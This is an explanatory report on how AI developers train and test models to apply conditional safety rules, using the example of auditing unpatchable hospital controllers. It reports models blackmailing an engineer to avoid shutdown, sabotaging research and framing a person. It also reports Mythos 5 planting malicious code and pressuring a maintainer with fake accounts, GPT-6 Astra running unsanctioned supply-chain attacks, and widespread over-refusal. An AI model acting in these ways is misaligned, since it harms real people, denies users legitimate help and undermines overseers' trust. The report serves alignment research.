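In older methods, developers used a written policy to label answers as good or bad and then trained the model on the labels. The model never saw the policy and had to work out the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the model the policy itself. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The training has four steps:

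1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model a set of requests, each with the relevant part of the safety policy attached, and records the model's reasoning and answers. A scoring model that can read the policy filters out the poor ones.
3. It deletes the policy text from these records and trains the model on what remains. The model learns what the policy contains and how to reason about it.
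4. The model answers more requests, and the scoring model rewards the answers that follow the policy. This last step is reinforcement learning.

People write the policy but not the example answers, so a developer can add a rule without paying anyone to write thousands of them. In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple letter code to ask how to take payments that the police cannot trace. The o1 model decodes the message, works out which rule applies and declines.

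OpenAI compared o1 with other models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and reported that o1 was better at refusing disguised malicious requests and refused fewer harmless ones. It also reported good results in situations unlike those in the training data.

This method suits a conditional rule fairly well, because a written policy can state the condition. The policy could say that a missing patch makes a flaw more dangerous, and the recorded reasoning could show the model checking whether a patch exists. But the reasoning can use only the request and the information the model already has. If the training requests look like the hospital engineer's, with a firmware file and five words, the recorded reasoning will have to include a guess about whether a patch exists, and training on it would teach the model to guess too.

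The examples also depend on the model that writes them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used strong models as teachers to write examples for weaker ones and found that larger teachers were safer. A teacher that misclassifies a discontinued product as supported would presumably pass that error on.

A developer can also give the model its rules at the time of use. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tested a method for this called ALIGN3. The model first reasons about how to be useful, applies the safety rules near the end of its reasoning, and then checks its plan against all the rules before answering. This reduced safety violations with little extra computation. A rule supplied this way is easy to revise, which would help if a developer changed its policy on legacy systems.

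### Rewarding a safe and useful answer

OpenAI's firework example shows a weakness of its earlier o3 model, which had learned to either comply or refuse. Given two requests for the same technical details, o3 answered the neutrally worded one in full and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

Safe-completion training, with which OpenAI replaced that approach, builds on deliberative alignment but changes the examples and the reward. The examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

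r = h × s

A response with a serious violation gets a safety score of 0, so it receives no reward however helpful it is. A borderline response gets a safety score between 0 and the maximum. A response can score high on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives, so a partial answer can score higher than a full one.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a full audit of the hospital's controller scores 0.9 for helpfulness, and that advice on isolating the controller scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. If the controller can be patched, the audit might score 0.9 for safety, giving it a combined score of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.6 for the advice. If no fix exists and the audit's safety score drops to 0.5, its combined score is only 0.45, so the advice scores higher. Changing the safety score based on whether a fix exists is therefore enough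 for training to move the model from one kind of answer to the other.

In OpenAI's version, however, the scoring models receive only the request and the final answer. If neither shows whether a fix exists, the models will score an audit of an abandoned controller the same as an audit of a supported one.

OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing is also a slightly awkward fit, because its test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Revealing a flaw lowers that barrier whether or not a patch is coming. The lack of a patch mainly affects how long the barrier stays low, so a developer would probably have to add duration to the policy. Linder and colleagues partly accounted for duration by including reversibility in their risk rating.

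A partial answer also has to make clear what it omits, and the reward might not ensure this. OpenAI's helpfulness score gives credit for transparent refusals. But if the scoring model has no information about a serious flaw in the controller, it could give high marks for both safety and helpfulness to an audit that conceals the flaw, and training would then reward a false report that the controller has no serious flaws.

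### What safe-completion training achieved

To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training, and it also compared o3 with GPT-5. The models answered about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Some of that gain may have come from GPT-5 being newer and more capable.

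The matched pair of models is better evidence. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models' answers to 2,000 requests on illicit topics. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers considered clearly unsafe.

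OpenAI looked separately at biology, where much of the knowledge is dual-use. On 620 requests, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A similar reduction in harm would be valuable for legacy systems, since wrongly revealing a weak area does less damage than wrongly supplying an exploit.

OpenAI gave no separate figures for cybersecurity, which it counted as part of illicit wrongdoing. In the matched pair, the new method did slightly worse on malicious requests in that category, though OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably minor. The grading also depends on judgments that people could dispute, and OpenAI gives "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example of a request whose intent is unclear.

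### Screening requests with a classifier

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and rely on a classifier. According to Linder and colleagues, developers usually start with a detailed written policy, use people and models to derive example requests from it, and train a system to refuse or flag the malicious ones. The classifier can stop a request that the model would have answered.

Such classifiers can be hard to defeat. Testers attacked a prototype from Anthropic for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards in general. But the study of Opus 5's filters found that classifiers can also be a large source of over-refusal.

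A classifier can apply a condition that is visible in the material it screens. Anthropic's rule about source code and compiled software works because the two kinds of file look different. A firmware file does not show whether a fix is coming, so a classifier would have the same trouble with that condition as the model.

Anthropic has also described research on a more drastic kind of access control, which puts dual-use knowledge in separate modules of a model that a developer can switch on or off. This might suit a rule that depends on who the user is, since a verified hospital could get a module that an anonymous user could not. It is a poor fit for a rule that depends on whether a system can be patched, because a model needs the same knowledge to find a flaw in an abandoned controller as in a supported one.

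### Do trained principles carry over to new cases?

No developer can write an example for every abandoned product, so a trained rule has to carry over to equipment that never appeared in training. Some of the best evidence on how training carries over to new situations comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different problem. Older Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it still blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

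| Extra training | Size in tokens | Rate of bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Surprisingly, training on thousands of examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the test barely improved the model's behavior (second row). Examples that explained the decision worked much better.

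The advice in the last row was less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. It still did as well as a dataset 28 times larger. Much of its effect came from having Claude rewrite each reply to fit the relevant section of its constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In the best case, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

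This suggests that training a model on many examples of declining to audit old controllers would do little. Training it on explanations of why a permanent flaw is more dangerous might carry over better, for instance from a controller to a phone chip.

The comparison has a weakness, however. An AI should practically never blackmail anyone, so a model can do well on these dilemmas by becoming more scrupulous in general. A conditional rule requires different answers to requests that look alike. A model that only became more cautious might refuse to examine any old firmware, including firmware that the manufacturer still patches.

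Campbell and colleagues found signs of this kind of spillover in the student competition. For each request that a model refused, they looked at the ten requests closest to it in meaning. The models had refused 32.7% of these similar requests and 12.3% of other requests. The models date from 2024, but the pattern is what one would expect if models learn to avoid a subject when their developers meant to teach them a distinction.

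Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, tested a limited set of scenarios, and do not fully understand why some of the methods work. Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, was more pessimistic in December. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carry over much better than others, while Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out.

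*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents worked by improving scores on public benchmarks, so to use them on a rule about patches, a developer would first need a benchmark that measures whether a model follows the rule.

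### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A model can fail by helping an attacker (harmful compliance) or by refusing a legitimate user (over-refusal), and measuring only one of these is misleading. Campbell and colleagues point out that benchmarks such as HarmBench measure harmful compliance and count every refusal as a success. A model that refused all questions about old equipment would get a perfect score on such a test but be useless to the hospital. OR-Bench measures only over-refusal, so a model could get a perfect score by answering everyone, including attackers.

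According to Campbell and colleagues, FORTRESS measures both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks. CyberSecEval 2 is specific to security and measures a false refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests that a model refuses. Its requests are artificial and resemble the puzzles in hacking contests. The student competition supplied real requests, but only from people with permission, so it cannot show whether the models that refused students least often would also have helped attackers most often.

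Most of these tests also divide answers into refusals and everything else. That is too crude if the right response to a question about an abandoned controller is protective advice, or an audit without an exploit. OpenAI's safe-completion study used a four-point helpfulness scale, with 1 for a flat refusal, 2 for general safety information, 3 for a partial answer or a concrete alternative, and 4 for a full answer. Only safe answers get a helpfulness score, so being thorough cannot make up for being dangerous. Health-ORSC-Bench makes similar distinctions for medical questions, according to *OpenSafeIntent*.

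Even a test with a good scale can miss whether a model follows the condition if it reports only averages. For example, a test might include 100 requests about systems that can be patched, where the developer wants a full answer, and 100 about systems that cannot, where it wants a partial one. A model that always answers in full would score 50%, as would one that always gives a partial answer, though neither follows the rule. To detect the rule, a tester has to compare answers to requests that differ only in whether a patch exists.

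### Does any public test change only whether a fix exists?

Researchers already use matched requests to test other conditions. *OpenSafeIntent* uses them for the user's intent. Campbell and colleagues used them for claims of permission, and recommend that future tests measure whether models properly account for permission.

While developing their framework, Linder and colleagues looked for pairs of requests that seemed alike but might deserve different decisions. Some pairs differed only in the introduction or in the kind of system involved. When their categories could not separate a pair, they revised the categories. This is probably the closest published work to a test of patchability, because it treats facts about the system as a reason to answer differently. But its purpose was to improve a policy, and they did not describe any pairs that differed in whether a fix existed.

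No public test seems to compare requests that differ only in whether the system can be fixed. Nobody outside the developers can therefore know whether a current model answers differently when a controller cannot be patched, or whether any training method would make it do so. A model might already be more careful with old equipment, but existing figures could not show whether the cause was the missing patch, the age of the code or the word "hospital" in the request.

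### Observing what a model does

A model can correctly say whether a controller can be patched and how much help would be appropriate, then behave differently when doing a task. Asking it those questions is therefore not enough to test the rule.

The clearest example comes from a security test that went wrong in July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No one was harmed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations to find out why it happened.

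The model often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also often argued, invalidly, that its targets were only part of the simulation. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

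The same gap could affect a rule about old equipment. An agent auditing the hospital's devices might correctly state that it should not send test messages to a working controller, then send one anyway to confirm a flaw. That agent would get full marks on a questionnaire, so a tester would see the problem only by giving it a task and recording what it did.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Other AI models simulated the whole setting, so nothing Astra did could affect real people. Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, sometimes using fake identities to deceive software developers. To see what the model would attempt, AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the results do not measure what an ordinary user could get Astra to do.

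Testers can also read a model's written reasoning to see whether it considered the missing patch. Deliberative alignment makes this easier because it trains the model to refer to its rules. But the invalid arguments in the AISI study are a reason not to rely on what the model writes. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A newer model might therefore consider the missing patch without mentioning it, or mention it and then ignore it.

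It is still worth checking whether a model knows the rule. Kutasov and colleagues feared that a model might memorize its constitution without acting on it, but the models that remembered it better also tended to blackmail less. A model that cannot explain why an unfixable flaw matters is unlikely to handle one well. Even if it can explain, the tester still has to watch it work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behavior seriously even when the model believed its surroundings were not real. An agent that wrongly believed this about the hospital could stop real fans.
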